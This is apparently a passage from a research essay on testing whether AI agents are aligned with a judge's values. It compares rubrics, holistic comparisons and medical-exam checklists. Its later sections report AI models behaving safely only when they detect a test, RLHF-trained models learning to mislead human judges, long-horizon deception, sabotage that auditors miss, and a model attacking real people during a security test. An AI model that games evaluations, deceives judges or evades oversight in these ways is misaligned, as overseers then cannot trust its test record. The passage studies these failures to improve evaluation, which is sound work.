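Her colleague's disagreement doesn't show that the woman is wrong about whether an agent is aligned with her. Reliability still limits validity, but the relevant reliability is how consistent her own judgments are. Two judges with opposite values could both be perfectly reliable and both be right about whether an agent is aligned with their own values.

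Her colleague can still help by noticing a false statement that she missed, and she can then decide whether it matters to her. If his verdicts match hers about as often as her own verdicts match when she judges the same reply twice, he can also judge some replies for her. The replies used to check this have to include enough bad ones, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever their values.

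Agreement within a group helps to show that its members share a standard to test an agent against. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. They compared these choices with the advice of 25 language models. Where people largely agreed, even some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of cases. A group could reasonably count that against a model, though there could be a good reason for the unpopular advice.

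Where people split about evenly, a single model asked the same question repeatedly recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, and do not claim that an assistant should divide its advice in the same proportions as the public. A model that always takes one side of an even split is aligned with about half the group on that question, but the votes don't show whether it is aligned with the group as a whole.

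Ten people also give only a rough picture of a larger group. If 80% of the public preferred one action, ten randomly chosen people would be unanimous about 11% of the time. If 70% preferred it, ten people would split five to five about 10% of the time. Who the judges are also matters. The three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and even perfect agreement among them would have been weak evidence about what patients want or what psychiatrists elsewhere would say.

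When judges disagree, a tester can report their verdicts separately. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more from hearing that the chatbot meets A's standard on boundaries but fails C's than from an average score of 3, because the hospital could then decide whether its patients need the explicit reminder that C wanted.

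## Scoring with rubrics and judging the whole

The psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries had scored each reply on eight scales. The researchers could have asked them for one overall score instead, or shown them two replies at a time and asked which was better. Either method might have led to a different assessment of the same chatbot.

### Two choices at once

A tester can ask a judge to work through a list of rubric items or to consider a reply as a whole, and to score one reply or compare two. This gives four methods, shown here with questions about the man who is leaving his job.

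| | Score one reply | Compare two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Item by item | Does the praise put pressure on his decision? | Which reply puts less pressure on his decision? |
| As a whole | How good is this reply, from 1 to 10? | Which reply is better? |

People often compare rubric scores with overall preferences, which changes both whether judges use a list of criteria and whether they score one reply or compare two. If the overall preferences turn out better, that may be because people judge well without a list, or only because they find it easier to compare two replies than to place one on a scale.

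Comparing replies removes differences in how strictly judges score. If one psychiatrist scores two replies 5 and 4 and another scores them 3 and 2, both would choose the first reply. But a comparison doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable, and an agent could win every comparison with a worse agent and still be misaligned. To set a pass mark, a judge can pick a reply she finds barely acceptable and compare the agent's replies with it.

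Rubrics also vary in how finely they divide a judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for AI systems, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, which consist only of yes-or-no questions. Some researchers use the term "holistic rubric" for instructions on giving a single overall score.

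### How a rubric turns a reply into a number

A typical rubric awards points for good features and subtracts them for bad ones. Here is one for the two replies about the resignation letter.

| Rubric item | Points | Reply about unpaid leave | Reply with the compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the letter without changing its meaning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about an alternative to resigning | 2 | 2 | 0 |
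| Says something kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses praise to put pressure on a decision | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 |

The highest possible total is 7, so the replies score 86% and 29%. If the pass mark is 60%, only the reply about unpaid leave passes.

This matches the woman's verdict, but only because somebody thought of the item about pressure, which she could not put into words. Without that item, the totals would be 6 and 5, and both replies would pass. If nobody had thought of the item about alternatives either, the reply with the compliment would win 5 to 4.

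### Fifty-one lawyers and two methods

The most direct comparison of rubric scores with overall preferences is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in the client's favor or working out objections to a subpoena.

The researchers needed a criterion independent of both methods, so they deliberately varied the quality of the replies. They told the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write replies that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating such differences and found this one realistic.

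The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one reply from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, or chose the better reply in each of the three pairs. The rubrics had 2 to 26 items.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
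| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would match the intended order half the time. The rank correlations come from pooling all the lawyers' judgments of a task. With three levels, a correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0.5 means two neighboring levels are swapped, and random orders average zero. The pooled comparisons were therefore nearly always right or close to it, while the pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

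Judgments that were right only two-thirds of the time produced a correlation of 0.908 because they were pooled. Each pair of levels in each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A single judge who tests an agent against her own values does not get this benefit, so 66.9% is a better guide to how well she would do.

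Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Their average scores ranked a given pair of quality levels correctly in only 53% to 60% of tasks. In about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, replies of different quality earned the same points. When an excellent reply was compared with an intermediate one, it earned more points on an item 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. This fits Chen and colleagues' account that rubrics can separate poor replies from acceptable ones but are less precise in separating good from excellent.

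In the 206 cases where several lawyers had scored the same reply, Yang and colleagues found moderate agreement, with a reliability of 0.442. The rubric scores were therefore not simply noise, but they had little relation to the intended quality.

Eight model judges also matched the intended order more often when they compared replies. For one of them, GPT-5.4, average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate replies to 10.3 for excellent ones, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent replies ended up with slightly lower totals. Longer and more ambitious replies may have given it more to object to. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

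### How much of the advantage was length

The better replies were almost always longer. Always picking the longer reply would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, so the lawyers clearly considered more than length. To measure the influence of length, Yang and colleagues generated versions of the weaker replies that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons. They chose the excellent reply 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

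Suppose that being longer adds L to the excellent reply's chance of winning, being shorter subtracts L, and everything else about it adds Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

so L is 0.133 and Q is 0.070. On this model, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If the replies had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

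Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more of the problem. The estimate is also rough, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Still, 57% correct is not far above the 54.2% the lawyers reached with rubrics. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the methods would remain.

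Matching the intended order may also be a poor criterion. The lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched it less often than any other group, at 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, though there were only seven of them. They may have judged badly, or they may have disagreed that the "excellent" replies were better.

The study removed the list and the scale together, so it can't show which change helped the lawyers. If removing the list helped, that would be much more encouraging for a judge with implicit values, because it would mean that her overall verdict reflects something that experts leave out of their rubrics.

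### Structured interviews and good rubrics

Job interviews provide some of the strongest evidence for structure. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a written scale. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance and unstructured ones at 0.19. Part of that difference probably comes from asking everyone the same questions rather than from the scoring. In OpenAI's "vibe checks", testers could likewise give every model the same requests and score the replies on a written scale.

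*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied written rubrics for AI replies, using 1,147 pairs of replies that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the replies. The rubrics included requirements the user had not stated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

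Two people then judged 100 of the pairs, once with the human-written rubrics and once with rubrics that Google's Gemini had generated. Gemini judged the same pairs. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the preference people had recorded for that pair.

| Judge | With human-written rubrics | With generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so the 92% does not show that rubrics improved people's judgment. But the 61% suggests that a poor rubric can hold people back, since two people who could reach 92% did only a little better than guessing.

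In the main experiment, seven model judges evaluated 39% to 57% of the pairs correctly with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with human-written rubrics. The models could apply good rubric items but had trouble thinking of them. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the reply to point out the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored a reply that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the real rate.

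The human-written rubrics are encouraging for someone who cannot state her values in general, because the experts only had to say what a good reply to one request would need. The woman with the two replies may never find a general rule about praise, but she might be able to write "do not use praise to influence whether he resigns" for this request. CoVal's participants also wrote items for individual requests, though with mixed success.

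These results seem to conflict with the lawyers' results, but the two studies compared different kinds of replies. In the legal study, the better reply was nearly always longer, so an overall impression that favored length would usually be right. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which a favorable first impression would be wrong. Their worse replies also tended to break a specific requirement, which a yes-or-no item can catch, while the legal replies differed in how deep and precise they were.

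### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall impressions for decades. In a typical clinical examination, a student moves between stations and performs a task at each, such as taking a patient's history. An examiner ticks off steps on a checklist, rates the performance as a whole, or does both. Both methods score one student at a time, so comparing them isolates the effect of using a checklist rather than an overall rating.

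Checklists make examiners' judgments more uniform, but *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that they often miss why a student did badly, such as a gap in knowledge or reasoning. Global ratings can reflect the reason, but they leave more room for bias. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, reports that many studies have suggested that global ratings, or ratings of a few broad skills, indicate competence better than checklists do. One reason may be that an experienced doctor can reach the right diagnosis in fewer steps and lose points for skipping the others.

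*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring 144 performances. The checklist was the least reliable. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global ratings and 0.14 with a knowledge test, which is low enough to be chance. The global ratings correlated with the knowledge test at 0.27, which is still weak. A nine-item scale of broader skills correlated with the global ratings at 0.85.

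*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 doctors performing heart ultrasounds, reached a different result. The checklist and the global rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that their checklist did well because it scored each item from one to five instead of yes or no. They also point out that global ratings take less time, and that the time saved could go toward more cases or more examiners.

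In some of these studies, the global ratings may reflect the checklist as well as the raters' overall impressions. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), for example, raters filled in the checklist before giving the global rating, which may have drawn their attention to steps they would otherwise have missed.

If a checklist gives a point for recommending professional help, an AI agent could earn it by adding the same sentence to every reply, a tactic few students could use. A judge who considers the whole reply may notice that the sentence doesn't belong in an answer about how to boil an egg.

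### Structured professional judgment

Psychologists who assess the risk of violence often combine a list of risk factors with an overall judgment, an approach called structured professional judgment. One widely used guide, the HCR-20, has 20 items, including previous violence, problems with drugs or alcohol, and lack of insight. The assessor rates whether each item is present, then judges whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings.

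In 2003, Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart published a study of 100 psychiatric patients released after courts found them not guilty because of mental illness. The assessors' final judgments predicted later violence, and combining them with the summed item scores improved on the prediction from the sum alone. This is one modest study, and it runs against the general finding that fixed formulas match or beat human judgment.

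Structured professional judgment helps people notice evidence but leaves the weighing to them, which is odd given that finding, since people tend to be better at noticing evidence than at weighing it. The method makes more sense when nobody knows the right weights or when a rare fact could outweigh everything else, and both are common in judging AI agents. A judge could work through a fixed list for each agent and give an overall verdict, while a tester calculates the total from the list. If the judge's verdicts regularly differ from the totals, the tester can ask her what she saw in those cases.

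### Missing items and halo effects

Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any finite set of rubric items, the scores are uncorrelated with some set of values. For example, a judge who cares only whether an agent manipulates people may learn nothing useful from a rubric that covers spelling, length and tone.

Generated rubrics also tend to omit the same kinds of items. When Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics, the rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the items that human experts had written. The generated rubrics concentrated on the visible form of a reply and often missed whether the request was possible or safe to fulfill. On safety requests, the best methods using generated rubrics were right less than 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for human-written rubrics. A model judge whose checklist rewards following a harmful request will mark down an agent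 that refuses.

Another problem is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores on individual items, as when the students who disliked a cold teacher also found his accent irritating. A judge who likes a reply may give it high marks for accuracy, clarity and kindness without checking each one. The scores then look like several pieces of evidence when they record the same impression several times. The correlation of 0.85 between the global ratings and the nine-item scale in emergency care could mean that the nine items cover what matters, or that impressed examiners gave high marks for everything.

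The same ambiguity affects a result from Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They used a dataset in which four people compared each pair of replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. They looked at cases where one reply was better on at least one item and worse on none. A person's overall choice contradicted their own item judgments in only 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%), but it contradicted the average item judgments of the other three people in 780 (28.8%).

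Each person's item judgments may have captured what that person valued, or people may have decided which reply they liked and then filled in the items to match. Either way, a colleague's item scores can be a poor substitute for the woman's own.

Scoring items separately can reduce halo effects. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this with two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, using yes-or-no questions about whether replies followed instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.17 when it answered all the questions about a reply together and 0.46 when it answered each in a separate request. Answering them together made the models answer "yes" too often. A human judge can do something similar by scoring all the replies on one item before moving on to the next.

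### When one reply is safer and the other is shorter

A rubric can contain all the right items and still not determine which reply is better. Suppose a user asks whether they can mix bleach and vinegar to clean a shower. Reply A says no, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, and adds that anyone who has already mixed them should get into fresh air. Reply B says no, because the mixture gives off toxic gas, and adds nothing else. The rubric has items for correctness, safety and concision. Both replies are correct, A is better on safety, and B is better on concision.

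Pan and colleagues offer a way to check whether a rubric settles such a case. Give each item a weight so that the weights add up to 1. For each item, write +1 if A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. A's lead is the sum of each weight times its number, which here comes to

(weight of safety) − (weight of concision).

The next step is to calculate A's lead over B for every set of weights that the rubric allows. A wins if the lead is always above zero, and B wins if it is always below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner, and anyone who names one has added a value judgment of their own.

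| What the judge has said about the weights | A's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each is between 0.2 and 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Undecided |
| All three are equal | 0 | Undecided |
| Each is between 0.2 and 0.6, and safety weighs at least 0.1 more than concision | 0.1 to 0.4 | A |

In the last row, a judge who cannot give exact weights only has to say that safety counts for clearly more than concision, which she may know without knowing how much more.

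If she says nothing, whoever applies the rubric may just count items. Suppose the rubric also has an item for friendliness, and B is friendlier. B then wins on brevity and friendliness, while A wins only on telling someone to get away from the gas, so a judge who counts items will choose B.

Pan and colleagues found that some AI models choose the reply that is better on more items, even when told not to. They gave six models the correct item scores for 1,345 pairs of replies in which each reply was better on at least one item, and told them to withhold a verdict in such cases. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs. In 577 cases, a model chose the same reply after the two were swapped, and it was always the one that was better on more items.

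Models that reason before answering followed the rule almost perfectly when they received the item scores. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol judged the text of 400 conflicting presentations with no rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it did not mention the assumption it had used to decide.

A partial rule can settle some conflicts and send the rest to a person. One rule Pan and colleagues tried has four items whose weights sum to 1, with every weight at least 0.10. Safety can weigh up to 0.55 and each of the others up to 0.40. If B is better on three items and A only on safety, B's lead is 1 − 2 × (weight of safety). Depending on that weight, the lead can be positive or as low as −0.10, so the rule gives no verdict. If A is better only on style, B leads by at least 0.20 and wins.

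They tested this on people's ratings of everyday conversations with chatbots. When the items split three to one, people's overall choices went against the majority in about 6% of cases if safety was the item that disagreed, and in about 3% if it was another item. People gave safety some extra weight, but they usually sided with the majority. Many of these conversations probably had little at stake, so the result may not hold for questions about toxic gas.

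A judge can also reveal her trade-offs by choosing between conflicting replies, just as the choices in Brown and colleagues' test narrow down a robot's weights. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people, using up to four earlier choices from each, and found weights that fitted the choices of 78 of them. But using these weights to settle new conflicts gave the wrong answer in 16 of 106 cases (15%), compared with less than 1% where there was no conflict. So few choices may not be enough to determine the weights, or people's trade-offs may change from one request to another.

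In any rubric that adds up weighted scores, a large enough advantage in style can make up for a small loss of safety. A judge who never accepts that trade has to make safety a separate pass-or-fail rule.

### Clearer rubrics and model judges

Developers increasingly have several model judges apply the same rubric. When the judges disagree, an obvious remedy is to clarify the rubric items they disagree about. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five model judges on news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogues that people had already rated.

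An editor model split each rubric into smaller items, and the five judges applied them to a sample of the material. The editor then rewrote the items the judges disagreed on most, adding examples where it could. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of the other items in the same way. Nobody used the human ratings until the end.

On the news summaries, clarifying the disputed items raised the judges' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting the other items did not have this effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical conversations and the dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

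A likely explanation is that the editor did not know what people meant by a vague item. If "relevant" can mean two things, the editor can choose one and all five judges will follow it, even if people meant the other. Someone who knows the intended meaning has to make that choice.

Removing disputed items has worked better in one case. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the agreement among model judges to estimate how consistently they can apply each item, then drops the items that score poorly. On the lawyers' rubrics from JudgmentBench, this raised the models' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. However, the remaining items cover less. If model judges disagree about whether praise puts pressure on someone, the procedure could remove the item the woman cares about most and leave only items that reliably measure whether the letter is tidy.

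Agreement among judges is, by itself, a poor basis for choosing a rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) compared rubrics from several sources on a range of measures, and six methods each came first on at least one. The rubrics that produced the most agreement among judges did not best predict people's preferences.

People can also reach agreement by discussing a rubric. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people scored how well AI answers met users' preferences, and at first they agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.27). After they discussed where one score ended and the next began, they rescored the same answers and gave identical scores 80% of the time. They may have partly remembered what the other had said, so a fairer test would use new answers.

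Splitting an overall judgment into parts does not reliably bring models' scores closer to people's either. Huynh and colleagues compared holistic and analytic rubrics for student essays and for replies to instructions, checking each kind of model score against people's scores of the same kind. For one essay task, GPT-4o's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.44 with people's, and the correlations for separate qualities ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. For another, the correlation was 0.70 for the overall score and 0.63 to 0.67 for the separate ones. For replies to instructions, it was 0.54 for the overall score and 0.46 for the yes-or-no items.

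The researchers suggest that dividing the judgment helped on the first essay task because its holistic rubric was very complicated and combined many decisions into one score. They suspect that counting "yes" answers did badly on the instructions because it weighted every item equally. Both models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### When each method does better

Overall comparisons are most useful when every reply meets the basic requirements and they differ only in degree, as with the legal replies. They also suit requests that have many good answers with little in common, since a list written for one good answer may penalize another. The tester should first match the replies for length and formatting, because otherwise the judge may be choosing the longer one. A single comparison is often wrong, so the tester needs many of them.

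A global rating of one reply is more useful when the tester needs to know whether the reply is good enough. It works best when the judge knows the subject well and has seen a wide range of replies, so that scores stay consistent through the day. It is also quick, which leaves time to read more of the agent's behavior.

Rubrics work better than judging the whole reply when people can name a fault in advance, such as an invented interest rate, and a polished reply might hide it. They are also better when other people have to check the verdict. The best items come from someone who understands what the particular request needs. The rubric should include a rule for settling conflicts or specify who will settle them.

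A judge with implicit values can use both methods on the same replies. She should give her overall verdict first and score the items on another day, so that she is less likely to make the scores fit the verdict. The tester can then collect the pairs of replies where the verdict and the scores disagree. If the reply with the compliment scores higher on the rubric but she prefers the other, the tester can show her new versions of both that match in length and formatting. If her preference disappears, she was probably responding to length or formatting. If it remains, the rubric may be missing an item or giving one the wrong weight.

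## What behavior can reveal about an agent's values

A judge can only assess the behavior she sees, whether she uses a rubric or an overall impression. Even if she judges every reply correctly, she could approve a misaligned agent, because agents with different values can give the same replies.

### Different values behind the same reply

Of three hypothetical assistants, the first values what is good for the user, the second values the user's approval, and the third values long conversations. A man who is leaving his job asks each of them to tidy his resignation letter. All three tidy it and ask whether he has looked into unpaid leave. The first asks because the question could help him, the second because he will probably appreciate it, and the third because it keeps him talking. A woman who reviews the replies rightly approves of all three. The assistants' different values would affect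 their behavior only in other situations.

| Situation | Values the user's good | Values approval | Values long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants a tidier letter | Tidies it and asks about leave | Tidies it and asks about leave | Tidies it and asks about leave |
| He hopes for praise for a badly flawed plan | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan | Points out the flaw and offers to work through it |
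| It is late and he has his answer | Says good night | Says good night | Raises another topic |

A tester who thinks to try both the flawed plan and the late hour can tell all three apart. The tester needs to detect only the differences in values that change what the agent does after the test. Brown and colleagues' robot, for example, values everything twice as much as the judge does, but this difference doesn't matter because the robot always makes the same choices as the judge would.

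An assistant could act in the user's interest when a conversation looks like a test and prolong the conversation when it does not. If all the tester's conversations look like tests, this assistant will pass every one, however many situations the tester invents.

### A limit on behavioral tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about agents of this kind. It has three assumptions:

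- The tester sees how the agent behaves in a finite set of situations and has no other evidence.
- The agent's behavior can depend on something it observes that tends to accompany tests, such as the wording of its instructions.
- At least two possible sets of values lead to the same behavior in every tested situation and to different behavior elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test limited to those situations can tell the two sets of values apart. The probability of a test record depends on what the tester does and how the agent responds, and both agents give each response with the same probability. Both are therefore equally likely to produce any given record, however many times the test is repeated.

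The theorem relies most on its last assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility, so its practical relevance depends on whether developers are likely to build agents that satisfy that assumption. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot has one fixed reward function and uses features the tester knows.

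A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large the hidden difference can be. Two agents cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge during the test, but only half the time afterwards. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. The other also tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each condition.

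| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when there are no guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The dangerous agent had a slightly better test record. An agent could also pass the tests without scheming if it had learned to rely on the guardrails and could not behave safely without them.

To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama 3.2, to give one label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they said it was in ordinary use. After training on about 1,500 examples, it gave the right label every time on new requests. This proves that such a model can exist, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce one, because the training directly rewarded the switch. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing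 their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 16% of 2,880 cases, and usually gave no valid label at all. A tester who varies the wording might therefore expose a switch as fragile as this one.

### What a behavioral test can still establish

Despite the theorem, behavior can show that an agent is misaligned, since a single act that no aligned agent would commit is enough. Test results can also put an upper limit on how often an agent is likely to misbehave under conditions like those of the test. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without a fault, its fault rate under those conditions is probably below 1%.

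In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. This is evidence of how the models act in such tests. How well it predicts their behavior in ordinary work depends partly on whether they can tell when they are being tested.

Testers can make that harder by removing the cues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behavior can differ between tests and real use:

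V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any act between tests and real use, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real use are equally common and the only cue is a yes-or-no sign that is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.20, so an agent that never lies in tests could lie in at most 20% of real conversations. If the sign is right 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 and the limit on V rises to 0.86. The formula limits how often behavior differs but not how much harm results, since an agent that behaves differently in one conversation in a million could still do something terrible in that conversation.

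Examining an agent's internal activity could also help, because two agents that act alike during a test may process the situation differently. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee that a tester would notice the difference.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people can tell from behavior what someone is hiding. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the judges had no special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually have given.

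In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Results varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance. People whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better than anyone else.

There are two obvious explanations for this poor record. Judges may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model equation. Their result was

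0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The correlation between people's judgments and whether the speaker was actually lying is 0.21. The available cues predict lying with a correlation of 0.36. Judges score 0.63 for how consistently they use those cues and 0.93 for how closely their weights match the right ones. Judges who used the right weights with perfect consistency would therefore reach only 0.36. If the cues were as informative as those in other lens model studies, which average 0.80, the same imperfect judges would reach about 0.47.

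Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other numbers because they could not measure it directly. They assumed that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the weighted cues. If judges do pick up a little more, as they do in other tasks, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, and weak cues are still the main limit.

The analysis also found that people do not know which cues they use. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about lying was that liars avoid eye contact. Yet eye contact correlated only weakly with people's actual judgments (−0.15), and averting one's gaze is not a valid sign of lying. People were more influenced by whether a speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and the cues they relied on overlapped considerably with the real signs of lying. If a tester replaced these people's impressions with their stated rule about eye contact, their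 judgments would probably become less accurate.

### From liars to AI agents

The 54% figure does not apply to people judging AI agents. An assistant that writes text has no face or voice, and instead of listening to it for 52 seconds, a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail, and check its claims against other sources. A misaligned agent may also never lie, just as the compliment about the good son may have been true even though the woman objected to it.

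Weak cues become more useful when there is more behavior to examine. The judges in these studies classified 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies. If their verdicts were independent, a few hundred statements would be enough to distinguish someone who always lied from someone who always told the truth. But the verdicts would not be independent, because a speaker who seems honest in one statement will probably seem honest in the next.

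Judging an AI agent may be harder in one respect. Developers train assistants on human approval, and this training can remove the signs that judges rely on. The liars in these studies had not practiced on thousands of judges and adjusted to their verdicts.

Better judges help little when the behavior they see contains few useful signs, and this finding from lie-detection research does carry over to AI agents. Hartwig and Bond recommend increasing the differences in behavior between liars and truth-tellers instead of teaching people which cues to look for. For AI agents, this means choosing situations in which different values lead to different acts, such as when someone hopes to hear praise for a flawed plan.

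### When wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to judges when a model learns from human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used tasks with known answers so they could count the judges' mistakes.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups assessed work the models produced before and after training, without knowing which was which.

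The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once to score highly on a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once on a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to do the same, so they rewarded programs for passing two very simple tests. This imitated the judges fairly well, since they also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

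| Task and source of reward | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Judges' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was barely more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

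Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges had not become careless. But the reading model's false arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible, and faulty programs now often passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its mistakes misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

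These models were small even in 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The judges also had little time and would presumably have done better with more. Still, the study is direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit its judges' weaknesses when nobody intends it to. Such a judge would think the agent's replies were improving and might take that as a sign of alignment.

The study also shows a weakness in testing detectors on planted faults. In earlier work, a detector that read a model's internal activity almost perfectly identified programs with a fault that researchers had planted. Wen and colleagues found that a similar detector did little better than guessing on errors that their own training had produced. People may have the same problem, so a judge who finds every planted fault could still miss one that arose by accident.

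Later studies looked at longer work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, gave 11 models a series of connected tasks, such as a 14-task consulting project for a startup, and introduced problems like missing data. Some models that seemed honest in short tests were substantially deceptive over the full series, and some deceptions could be detected only by comparing stages. The auditor was automated, so the study does not show how many of these deceptions people would have caught, but it suggests that a judge who reads forty unrelated replies could miss misconduct that develops over a long project. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors did not reliably beat chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is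 perfect.

### What models say and what they do

An agent may do things that it says are harmful, so asking it what it considers harmful may not avoid these difficulties. During a security test in July 2026, the AI model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

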